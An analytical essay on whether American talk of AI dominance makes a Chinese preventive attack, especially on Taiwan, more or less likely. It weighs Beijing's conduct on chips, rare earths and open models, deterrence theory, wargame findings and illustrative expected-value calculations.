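The American signals most likely to change Beijing's response are AI models that already exist. In June 2026, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) criticised the US government for telling Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. In July, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026) accused the United States of the "militarization" of AI, citing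 a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency was working with Anthropic to use Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

By August, a Hoover Institution news digest (2026) listed the Bloomberg headline "China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi". A headline is weak evidence, but it points to a source of fear other than speeches. A model that can break into Chinese networks is dangerous now, whether or not it leads to AGI. If Chinese officials came to believe that the United States was gaining a permanent lead, that belief would probably start with a model like this.

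The most combative remark came from Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he told a conference in Malaysia, according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Taken literally, this could justify preventive action, because stopping another country from achieving dominance might require force. But Gao isn't an official and can't commit China to anything. He also had peaceful means in mind: open-source models, which would weaken American control of the technology, and China's hold on rare earths, which could make it harder for Washington to turn AI into weapons. He seemed confident that both would work.

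### What a frightened government would do

Public statements can hide fear, so China's conduct is a useful check on them. If its leaders believed that the United States would gain a decisive advantage within a few years, they would probably start a crash programme to build AGI or try to sabotage the American one. They might speed up preparations to attack or blockade Taiwan and give AI as the reason. They would also struggle to keep the urgency out of what they told their own officials.

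Xi's phrase "critical moment" comes closest to urgent language, but he used it to argue for basic research and industrial upgrading, which take years to pay off. There is no good public evidence of a crash programme either. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in one. Commenting on the Politburo session, Loke noted that Beijing had widened access to data and computing power instead of backing a few AGI companies.

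The lack of a visible crash programme makes it less likely that Chinese leaders expect the US to gain a decisive advantage, but doesn't rule it out. Suppose an outside analyst starts by putting the chance that they expect this at 20%. If they do, the analyst might have only a 50% chance of seeing a crash programme, because Beijing could hide one or lack the chips for it. If they don't, the chance of seeing one might be 5%. With these invented numbers, seeing no programme lowers the analyst's estimate from 20% to about 12%.

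#### Chips

China's drive to make its own chips would make sense under any of the three conclusions, so its refusal of most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell is better evidence of which one its leaders have reached. A government that expected to lose permanently within a few years would want every good chip it could get. Beijing instead reserved its market for Chinese processors, a choice that will benefit China only if the competition lasts a long time.

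Beijing may also have feared that Washington would cut off chip supplies again once Chinese companies depended on them. A frightened government could share that worry, but it would probably take the chips anyway while building its own.

The November rule was a harder test for Beijing. In the days that followed, Beijing threatened to retaliate, asked for talks and went ahead with the summit. Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, The Business Times reports. The rule put most of the rented computing power at risk. Shares in MiniMax and Z.AI, two Chinese AI developers, fell by more than 6% the day after the rule came out. Shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, a Chinese chipmaker,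 rose by as much as 9% because investors expected more demand for Chinese-made chips.

#### Rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets for products such as cars and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export several of them. That October it announced much wider controls, under which officials would review case by case exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. Trump and Xi then agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, and China suspended the wider controls.

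The truce depended partly on an unspoken understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals, according to The Business Times. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly, and the chip rule then put the understanding in doubt. As of mid-November, the truce was due to expire in January.

China has mostly used these minerals to bargain over tariffs and export controls, tightening supply when Washington applied pressure and loosening it in return for concessions. It has not imposed the full embargo that Gao suggested as a way to hold back American AI and weapons. Bargaining like this makes sense only if Beijing expects there will still be something to bargain over. Beijing could also be saving the embargo for a war or a blockade.

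China's hold on rare earths may weaken with time, whatever happens in AI. The Straits Times reports that Trump was promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan in November to reduce their reliance on "any single foreign supplier" for critical minerals. If those deals succeed, Chinese leaders could feel they are running out of time to use their best means of retaliation, even if no one mentions AGI.

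#### Open models

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, and the government encourages this. This suggests that Beijing does not expect AI to decide who dominates the world, because a government that did would be unlikely to let its companies give away so much of the technology.

There are more ordinary explanations for China's open models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that export controls pushed China towards spreading cheap models that are almost as good as the best, because it couldn't match American computing power. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that developers around the world build on the open models, which helps Chinese companies and earns China goodwill. A country that is slightly behind also loses little by publishing its models, since the leader already has most of what they reveal. Beijing would reveal much more about how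 it sees the threat if it ordered its companies to stop publishing once they were ahead, or once it thought an American breakthrough was near.

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. In his speech on 17 July, Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, and offered 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings.

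These projects suit a government that expects to be competing for influence in the 2030s. They would do almost nothing to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage in 2028. Mediafax's *China vrea să conducă lumea în era AI* suggests that WAICO could give Beijing a permanent way to influence technical standards and how poorer countries build their digital systems. Xi's talk of cooperation and his complaint about a solo performance are both compatible with that aim, because a country worried about an American monopoly would want customers and allies of its own.

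China could be doing all this while preparing for something worse. A training programme for foreign officials costs little and wouldn't interfere with a secret AGI laboratory. WAICO is therefore weaker evidence than Beijing's decision to give up the H200s, which a frightened government would have badly wanted.

#### Sabotage and Taiwan

Sabotage is much harder for outsiders to assess, because a country that damaged a data centre would try to make it look like an accident. The American agencies' accusation in September was about copying through distillation, which helps a country that is behind to catch up. Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to do this even if they think AGI is decades away.

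Some of the preparations for an attack on Taiwan are visible, but they don't reveal Beijing's reasons for making them. The PLA was working towards its 2027 goal long before the Commission proposed an AGI Manhattan Project, so new landing vessels in 2026 don't show that AI has made Xi more impatient. A sudden speed-up after an American breakthrough would be better evidence. The officials who spoke to Reuters in the autumn instead said that Xi's own purges were slowing the preparations.

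Mao, Guo and the Commerce Ministry did not connect AI with Taiwan in their replies either. If Chinese commanders did want to move against Taiwan sooner because of American AI, they would argue for it in classified papers, and a spokesperson would be very unlikely to mention it.

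## The argument that Beijing could see a closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick set out this argument in August 2025. If Chinese leaders came to fear that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they would have a new reason to act sooner against Taiwan. Taking the island would achieve unification and also cut the United States off from Taiwanese chips, which could even up the competition in AI.

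Powers-Riggs and Bresnick didn't claim that Beijing already thought this way. They considered it debatable whether Xi believed AGI was imminent, but wrote that progress in American labs, continued chip controls, and escalating rhetoric in Washington and Silicon Valley could force him to reconsider. They didn't try to separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the other two.

A fear of falling behind would not be enough to justify a war. Chinese leaders would have to believe five things:

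- AGI is near.
- It will give its owner a decisive advantage.
- The United States will have it alone, at least for long enough to use it.
- Cutting off Taiwan's chips would prevent this.
- A war would be better than American domination.

American speeches could do a lot to strengthen some of these beliefs and almost nothing to strengthen others.

### Whether AGI is near

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the "soaring rhetoric" of Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk did much to persuade policymakers in Washington that AGI could arrive within a few years. The same rhetoric could persuade people in Beijing, but it would meet more resistance there. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence.

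Those doubts might not last, because a working system would be stronger evidence than any speech. IAPS also expects China to follow American projects closely, and thinks the projects' security is probably too weak to keep Chinese spies out. If so, the rhetoric matters less than it seems to, because Beijing could check American claims against what the labs were doing. But spies can only report what researchers know, and researchers disagree about how close AGI is.

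The argument also requires AGI to be near, but not too near. If it were twenty years away, China would have time to build its own chips, and plants in Arizona would have time to replace much of Taiwan's production. If it were six months away, the Americans would probably already have all the chips they needed, and an attack on Taiwan's plants would come too late. An executive who promises AGI by next year therefore makes the threat sound more urgent, but gives Beijing less reason to think it could stop the Americans by attacking Taiwan.

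### Whether it would be decisive

Rhetoric can have the most influence here, because nobody can test the claim. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote a former special adviser to Biden who "would not want to live in a world" where China had AGI and the United States did not. A Chinese official could turn that remark into a warning about the United States by swapping the countries' names. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also quote David Sacks, who said that neither country could risk the other developing "a decisive advantage".

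In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that superintelligence would have to meet two conditions to provide such an advantage. It would have to bring a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities isn't at America's mercy.

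James Fearon doubts that any AI could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons. In his essay for Perry World House, he notes that North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Having more wealth or more tanks no longer lets one country conquer another that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. To change this, AI would have to let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or block every attempt to use them.

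Such a strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so Fearon can't see how even AGI could estimate the odds. The defender could also add decoys, choose routes at random and keep its command systems off any network. A perfect missile shield would be harder still, and a country facing one could smuggle small bombs past it. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but he isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among the most pressing problems by then.

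Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, Beijing may not agree with him. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. Chinese leaders would also take a great risk by trusting a political scientist's guess about the limits of AGI, which nobody has built yet.

AGI could still matter for Taiwan even if it couldn't defeat China's nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that the first country to use it well on the battlefield might be able to seize or hold territory that isn't vital to a nuclear rival. He guesses that defenders would gain more than attackers, because attackers must expose themselves crossing open ground. An American lead of this sort could make a landing on Taiwan hopeless while leaving China as safe from invasion as it is today. Chinese leaders who wanted the island could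 then see their window closing even if they didn't believe AGI would let the US dominate the world.

### Whether the United States would have it alone

Many of the Americans who promise AI dominance also warn that China is about to overtake the United States, usually when they want money or looser rules. A Chinese official who believed these warnings would have little reason to think that China's window was closing.

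The warnings are also more accurate. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves put the best Chinese models only a few months behind the American ones in 2025. Mueller suggests that China might be content as a "fast follower", letting the Americans find out what works and then copying it. A country with that plan doesn't need to stop the leader, and would have less to copy if it did.

A gap of a few months could still be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly, or if the United States stopped China from copying American research. Katzke and Futerman think this leaves Washington with a dilemma, because China can keep pace and has less reason to use force as long as its spies can steal that research. If American labs became impossible to steal from, Beijing would lose its easiest way of keeping up and might consider force. Tighter lab security would therefore be stronger evidence to Beijing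 of a coming monopoly than a speech about dominance could be, although companies also have to protect their models from criminals and terrorists.

### Whether cutting off Taiwan's chips would work

This belief is about engineering, so speeches hardly affect it. An attack on Taiwan would stop the supply of new chips, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working, and the companies that own them could keep training models. The shock might also give Washington the political will for the crash programme it has so far only talked about.

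Powers-Riggs and Bresnick claim only that an attack would slow the Americans down and give China a chance to catch up or pull ahead. A delay would help only if China could use the time, but it would have to build chips and train models while fighting a war or living under sanctions. Capturing the chip plants intact probably wouldn't help much, because they rely on foreign machines and materials that the United States and its allies would withhold.

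The American statements most relevant to this argument are about chip factories. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing might see a closing window for attacking Taiwan. That window shrinks as Arizona takes over more of Taiwan's chip production, and a little faster whenever TSMC brings forward the opening of an American plant. But once Arizona could replace Taiwan, attacking the island would not help China in AI, so that motive for war would disappear. Moving production to protect the United States from the effects of an attack on Taiwan may therefore make an attack slightly more tempting for a few years and much less tempting after that.

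### Whether war would be better than domination

Americans can affect this belief by describing what would happen to the loser. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". Many Americans remember 1991 as the happy end of the Cold War, but the Chinese Communist Party remembers it as the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and has spent the decades since trying to avoid the same fate.

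But a lost war could bring down the party sooner than AI would. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list reasons for Xi to hold back: youth unemployment, a property slump, falling investor confidence, and the armed forces' corruption scandals and lack of recent combat experience. American intelligence agencies thought Chinese officials considered a landing very risky. Xi could also try to slow the Americans or keep up with them without putting the country at risk.

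But Beijing wants Taiwan anyway, so the danger from American AI would not have to justify a war by itself. Together with the value of unification, it would only have to outweigh the harm Beijing expected from a war. The political calendar could add to the pressure. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that the party congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader, and that Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

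### How the beliefs combine

Each of these beliefs is at least conceivable, but Chinese leaders would have to hold all of them at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they rate American domination as a loss of 100 and a war over Taiwan as a loss of 60. War is then worth it only if it cuts the chance of domination by more than 60 percentage points.

An attack on Taiwan could reduce the chance of US domination only if AGI is near, AGI would be decisive, the United States would be the only country to have it, and losing Taiwan's chips would prevent that. If Chinese leaders give each condition a probability of 0.5, assuming the earlier ones are true, an attack would reduce the chance of domination by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. That is far too little to justify an attack, which would require them to be about 90% sure of each condition.

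If Beijing values unification at 30, its net loss from the war is only 30. The war would then be worth fighting if it cut the chance of domination by more than 0.3, and probabilities of 0.75 would be enough.

| Probability of each belief | Cut in the chance of domination | Worth a war costing 60? | Worth a war with a net cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | No | Yes, barely |
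| 0.9 | 0.66 | Yes, barely | Yes |

American rhetoric is most dangerous when it reaches leaders who are already close to acting, because its effect depends on what they already believe. Suppose a boast makes Chinese leaders 0.1 more confident that AGI would be decisive. If their confidence in each of the other three beliefs is 0.5, the boast adds only about 0.01 to what an attack could achieve. If it is 0.9, the boast adds about 0.07, nearly six times as much. The more doubtful leaders wouldn't attack even if speeches made them certain that AGI would be decisive, because that would only raise what an attack could achieve from 0.06 to 0.125.

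Doubts about the chips also limit how much Beijing could expect to gain from an attack, whatever Americans say about AGI. If Chinese planners saw only a 0.25 chance that losing Taiwan's plants would stop the Americans, they could not expect an attack to cut the chance of domination by more than 0.25. Even a war with a net loss of 30 wouldn't be worth it, however frightened they were.

The example also favors the case for war because it compares fighting only with doing nothing. Suppose a campaign of secret sabotage would bring losses of 5 and cut the chance of domination by 0.1, reducing the expected loss from domination by 10. Its net gain would be 5, compared with less than 2 for the war that was barely worth fighting at 0.75. Sabotage would be the better choice, so Beijing might accept the whole argument and still leave Taiwan alone.

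### When leaders attack to prevent a shift in power

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI might tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. RAND published a version of the study in 2025 as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, they found that the pressure to attack depends on four things:

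- what sort of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- what those would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or intolerable demands from it, will come anyway.

The pressure is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Repeating the American case for racing could lead Chinese leaders to expect all of this. The pressure falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because the country that is behind has time to catch up.

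My five-part list of beliefs above needs this correction.

If Chinese leaders thought a much stronger United States would leave them in peace, they would have no reason to fight, whatever their chances of winning. US officials make such restraint harder to believe in when they describe AI as a contest that one side has to lose.

Even so, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. Leaders "might roll the iron dice", as Burdette and Demelash put it, only if they believed that a shift in power would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, that force could prevent it, and that they could avoid a general war that would ruin them just as surely.

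They also found that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from getting one. A Chinese attack on Taiwan to prevent an American monopoly would therefore be less likely than an American attack to keep one, if the United States reached AGI first. This should reassure Taipei a little, but it might make a Chinese leader worry about the safety of China's data centres.

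Clark concludes that future conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform everything. He sees an awkward choice for people like himself, who want governments to take AI seriously but may make war more likely by persuading them. The worry is reasonable, but his conclusion goes too far, because leaders could be completely convinced about AGI and still decide that an attack would fail.

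RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the summary of a related paper, argues that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't gauge. Most American boasts are vague about both the timing and the danger, so they could easily discourage such risks.

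### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at Americans who want a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if Chinese leaders understand this, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival, and the belief that justifies racing would also justify attacking the US if it were about to win. Katzke and Futerman argue that Americans who use this belief to justify a race must also apply it when they consider how China would react, but they don't argue that the belief is true.

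They think China would have options besides submission and nuclear war. It might launch a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip plants, gambling that Washington's own fear of nuclear war would limit the response. Plants in Taiwan might look like safer targets than data centres in Texas because they aren't on American soil, but attacking them could still bring in American forces.

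Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all:

- China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat.
- Washington might hide its progress, but a project that large would show up in power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning, but a race that close would leave the Americans no time to spare for safety.

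American rhetoric makes it even less likely that China will overlook the importance of superintelligence or that a US project to build it could stay secret. Politicians who keep saying that superintelligence will decide everything draw China's attention to it, and a public call for a Manhattan Project alerts China that one may be coming. But warnings that China is close behind work against the fear of a closing window, because they imply that China could still win.

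Katzke and Futerman give too little weight to the possibility that China doesn't expect an imminent American victory. Beijing's conduct so far suggests that it doesn't, and American companies would keep building AI for profit even without Chinese rivals. The United States could get a long way towards AGI under those conditions without provoking an attack. The trap that Katzke and Futerman describe is a good objection to the argument for a state race, but it doesn't show that the present competition is leading to war.

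Suspicion can lead a government to accept a danger it would rather avoid. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control, it will build one. Beijing could make the same calculation about Washington, and every call for an American crash programme would give it a reason to put the chance of an American superintelligence above 20%.

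Katzke and Futerman still think that both countries should prefer restraint. In their table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, mutual racing is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back unless it is about 89% sure that the other will race. In the stag hunt with a payoff of 3 for racing alone, the limit was one third. The limit is higher here because they assume a race would be terrible, so their optimism depends on that assumption. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

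Some American strategists accept the logic of the trap and have based a proposal on it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter one another by threatening to attack any AI project that went too far. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to relying on threats of preventive war and recommends restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Whether or not the proposal is sound, it gives Beijing reason to think that serious people in the United States regard attacks on a rival's AI as a normal part of strategy.

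### What players do in simulations

Nobody has fought a war over AGI, so some researchers have studied games that simulate the race to build it. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game first developed in 2018, players act as governments and AI companies competing to build "radically transformative AI". The game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators about the patterns they had seen.

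The facilitators said that races often split the players into national blocs, and that the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Over the years, they became much more worried about a direct war over AI. This supports the idea that people who expect to lose a decisive race will consider force.

The results give less support to the part of the argument that concerns Taiwan. Players sometimes used force before the end of the game, mostly over Taiwan, and this could disrupt the supply of chips. But the facilitators described Taiwan as "not determinative", and found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it. Teams also often reached the final technology at the same time, and theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. The United States seldom had the kind of secure monopoly in these games that would justify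 a war to prevent it.

Katzke and Futerman cite the game as evidence that a country falling behind might attack, but it is weak evidence. The findings are the recollections of three people, who say "often" and "sometimes" rather than giving the share of games that ended in war. The designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and built the game around a race, so players never had to decide whether a race was happening. Players also faced no real consequences if their war went badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, so they would presumably find it harder still to think like Xi.

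RAND research offers a narrower result that fits the argument better. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. How much time participants thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI. Everyone faced the same scenario, so the disagreement came from their beliefs, though people who favour aggressive policies may also be quicker to believe in first-mover advantages. The participants were also advising Washington, so the exercises don't show that Chinese officials would recommend an attack on Taiwan.

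### Whether states act on closing windows

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow doubted that states often behave like this. He wrote *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) after American strategists had warned for several years of a "window of vulnerability", a period when Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American missiles in their silos. He questioned the assumption behind these warnings, that a temporary advantage alone would tempt Moscow to attack.

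History gives him a good deal of support. In 1905 Germany had an excellent opportunity to attack France, whose ally Russia had just lost a war with Japan and was in revolution. Germany did not attack, and went to war nine years later, when Russia had largely recovered. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and was far ahead for years afterwards. Some Americans called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but no president started one.

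Mueller's essay for Perry World House suggests that a fear of falling behind can make leaders interested in using force, but that they still have to decide force is a good idea. Much of the writing about AI and war considers only the motive. Leaders who see a window closing also see that the costs of an attack are immediate and fairly certain, while the danger they hope to prevent may never arrive.

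Japan in 1941 is the most troubling exception. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Japanese leaders decided to fight before their reserves ran out. The resemblance to a China without advanced chips is obvious, and it is a reason not to take too much comfort from Lebow. But Japan could not produce the oil it needed, and each month of waiting left it weaker. China can make its own chips, although they are worse than Nvidia's and it makes too few. As long as Chinese leaders expect next year's chips to be better, they have a reason to wait.

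## The argument that claims of AI dominance deter

Americans who talk about dominance want to give Chinese leaders a stronger reason to wait by convincing them that an attack would fail. They think war becomes more likely when the United States looks weak. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, called this the World War II model, and others call it the *deterrence model*. In it, an aggressor underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight and goes too far. The opponents may have encouraged the mistake by offering compromises that looked like weakness. The opposite is the spiral model, in which threats make an enemy of a country that conciliation could have satisfied.

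Jervis didn't think the deterrence model fully explained even the Second World War. Hitler misjudged Britain, but both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required. A clear threat can correct a rival's mistake about American resolve, but it can't deter a government that would rather risk defeat than give up what it wants.

### Which model fits Beijing

According to Jervis, people who argue about the two models mostly disagree about what the rival wants. If Chinese leaders would take Taiwan whenever it looked easy, Washington has to keep it looking hard. If they mainly fear losing the island for good, threats alone could make things worse. Glaser likewise argued in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992) that the political effects of a military policy depend on the type of adversary.

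Rising tension wouldn't show whether the deterrence model or the spiral model is right. Jervis thought the increasingly strong threats that the United States and Japan exchanged in the 1930s mostly revealed goals that were already incompatible, though the exchange looks like a spiral. Beijing's response to American concessions would be better evidence. The deterrence model would fit if the PLA took bigger risks around Taiwan after Washington eased the pressure and pulled back after Washington showed strength, and the spiral model would fit if the PLA did the reverse. Washington's offer of H200 chips was a concession of sorts, but Beijing turned most of them away for industrial reasons, so its response provides little evidence about Taiwan.

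MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes, suggests some questions to ask about the rival:

- Is it an aggressor, and does it see itself as one?
- Are its demands legitimate, and does it believe they are?
- How strong is it?
- Would getting what it wants make it able to take more?

There are two reasons to be firm with China. It is strong, so it would be more likely to attribute a concession to its own threats, and control of Taiwan would probably make it stronger still. But Chinese leaders believe their claim to Taiwan is legitimate and don't consider themselves aggressors, and according to the notes, standing firm is more dangerous with governments like that.

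The best evidence for the deterrence model is the US intelligence finding that Chinese officials see a landing on Taiwan as very risky and have no plan to attempt one in 2027. This suggests that they weigh the odds, as the model requires. But AI was not among the factors the agencies reportedly listed. Beijing can probably be deterred, but there is little sign that boasts about AI deter it.

Jervis thought states overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it. Because states can't be sure how hostile a rival is, he advised them to choose policies that won't fail disastrously if they have misjudged it. That means combining threats with reassurance, though he admitted that neither officials nor scholars had fully worked out how to do this.

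People who say that American AI will deter China may mean any of four things:

- AI will help American and Taiwanese forces defeat an invasion.
- A visible commitment to AI shows American resolve.
- A large lead will convince Beijing that racing is futile and bring it to terms.
- Faster progress will shorten the dangerous period when nobody knows who is ahead.

### Making an invasion fail

James Fearon provides some of the best support for the claim about invasion, though he doubts that AI will transform world politics. He guesses in the Perry World House collection that AI would favour defenders, which fits Taiwan well because an invasion fleet would have to cross the strait in full view. He also expects AI to get better at breaking into military systems. Commanders would then trust their own equipment less, because they couldn't tell whether a failure was a fault or an intrusion. This would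 make complex operations riskier, and landing an army from the sea is among the most complex.

Fearon considers the possibility that China could also use AI to find and destroy American forces in the Western Pacific, which Chinese missiles already threaten, at the start of a war. A country that could clear every intruder out of its own networks while disabling its rival's would also have a great advantage, at least for a while. Fearon proposes making forces harder to find by relying more on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. The United States and its partners could do much of this with the technology they have now.

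AI could most plausibly deter an attack on Taiwan by helping to produce the weapons that would defend it, which doesn't require AGI or dominance. Fearon expects a delay between an AI system's ideas and working weapons, because people still have to build factories and train soldiers. He thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to improve its defence industry. A Chinese general planning a landing would need to know what missiles, drones and mines he would face, and he couldn't learn that from a claim that America is winning in AI. Even a strong defence of the beaches would do little to stop a blockade.

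### Showing resolve

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites Henry Kissinger's formula, in which deterrence is capability multiplied by will, multiplied by the rival's belief in both. Because the terms multiply, a very strong country that nobody expects to fight deters very little. Holmes, who teaches at the US Naval War College, describes peacetime competition as a war of impressions. Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns visibly on deck, so they looked stronger than American ships, which stored better missiles inside their hulls.

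Holmes was writing about weapons, but one could defend dominance rhetoric in the same way. Enormous data centres and confident presidential statements make American power more visible. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States will accept almost any sacrifice to stay ahead, they may be more careful about challenging it elsewhere.

The weakness of this argument is that a US president could be determined to win in AI, and spend heavily on data centres in Texas, yet still decide that Taiwan wasn't worth a nuclear war.

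A country that says AI will decide its future and gets its AI chips from Taiwan has an obvious reason to defend the island. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much risk each side will accept depends on how much it cares about the outcome, so its interests matter at least as much as its conventional strength. American talk about AI could therefore persuade Beijing that Washington would accept a higher risk of nuclear war over Taiwan than it used to.

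The deterrent effect of US reliance on Taiwan's chips would fade as plants in Arizona replaced Taiwan's. Every announcement that chip production is returning to the United States gives Beijing grounds to think that Washington will soon have less reason to fight for Taiwan. China's reasons for wanting Taiwan are much older than the AI industry and will remain after chip production moves.

### Persuading Beijing to give up the race

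Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the most ambitious claim in "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter on China in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China can still compete. He hopes a large enough American lead would show Beijing that it couldn't win and persuade it to accept an agreement.

Amodei's version, from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, relies more on rewards. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, then share the benefits with "a wider and wider group of countries" that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. As more countries joined, China would have fewer partners and less to gain from holding out. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the essay in a discussion of both proposals.

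Mateusz objects that supporters of racing rarely explain how the United States would use a lead in AI to make China obey. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. Its advantage over China is much smaller. An American lead might improve Washington's bargaining position, or even let it win a war with heavy losses, without letting it dictate terms. The two countries could then end up in a new cold war with better weapons.

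Supporters reply that AI will soon do AI research, so a small lead could quickly become overwhelming. It might, but as Mateusz points out, nobody knows what this would require or how far it would go, which means Washington would be basing its China policy on a process it can't yet predict.

The terms are another problem, because a one-party state is unlikely to feel safe in a world run by a coalition for promoting democracy. Chinese leaders might accept a bad deal to avoid a worse one, but only if they trusted the coalition to leave them in power afterwards. The Global Times' hostile reaction to Amodei's proposal of September 2026 suggests that announcing the strategy in advance makes the other side less receptive to it. The reaction doesn't prove that Beijing would never negotiate from a weaker position, since governments that expect to bargain often begin by denouncing the offer.

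### When the promise comes before the power

A lead that the United States already has might deter China. The most serious problem with using dominance rhetoric as a deterrent is that a promised lead can deter China only once the United States has it, and until then the promise may encourage China to act.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders rate a successful attack on Taiwan at 100, a failed one at −60, and no attack at 0. They think an attack now would have a 40% chance of success, which makes it worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60, or 4. They expect the chance to rise to 50% in five years, when an attack would be worth 20, so they wait.

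Now suppose that American speeches convince them that AI will cut the chance of success to 10% in five years. An attack then would be worth −44, so they would not launch one, which makes waiting worth 0. Attacking now is still worth 4, so it becomes their best choice. The speeches would therefore lead them to attack now instead of in five years.

| Chance of success today | Value of attacking now | Best choice if the odds will improve to 50% | Best choice if the odds will fall to 10% |
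|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −12 | Wait | Don't attack |
| 40% | 4 | Wait | Attack now |

Whether the promise is dangerous depends on an attack's chance of success today. If that chance were 30%, an attack now would be worth −12, and the same speeches would leave China deterred both now and later. With these payoffs, the danger begins when the chance reaches 37.5%. It also depends on how sure Chinese leaders are that the promised superiority will arrive. If they expected to find out before having to decide, they would attack now only if they were more than 80% sure. At even odds, waiting would still be worth 10.

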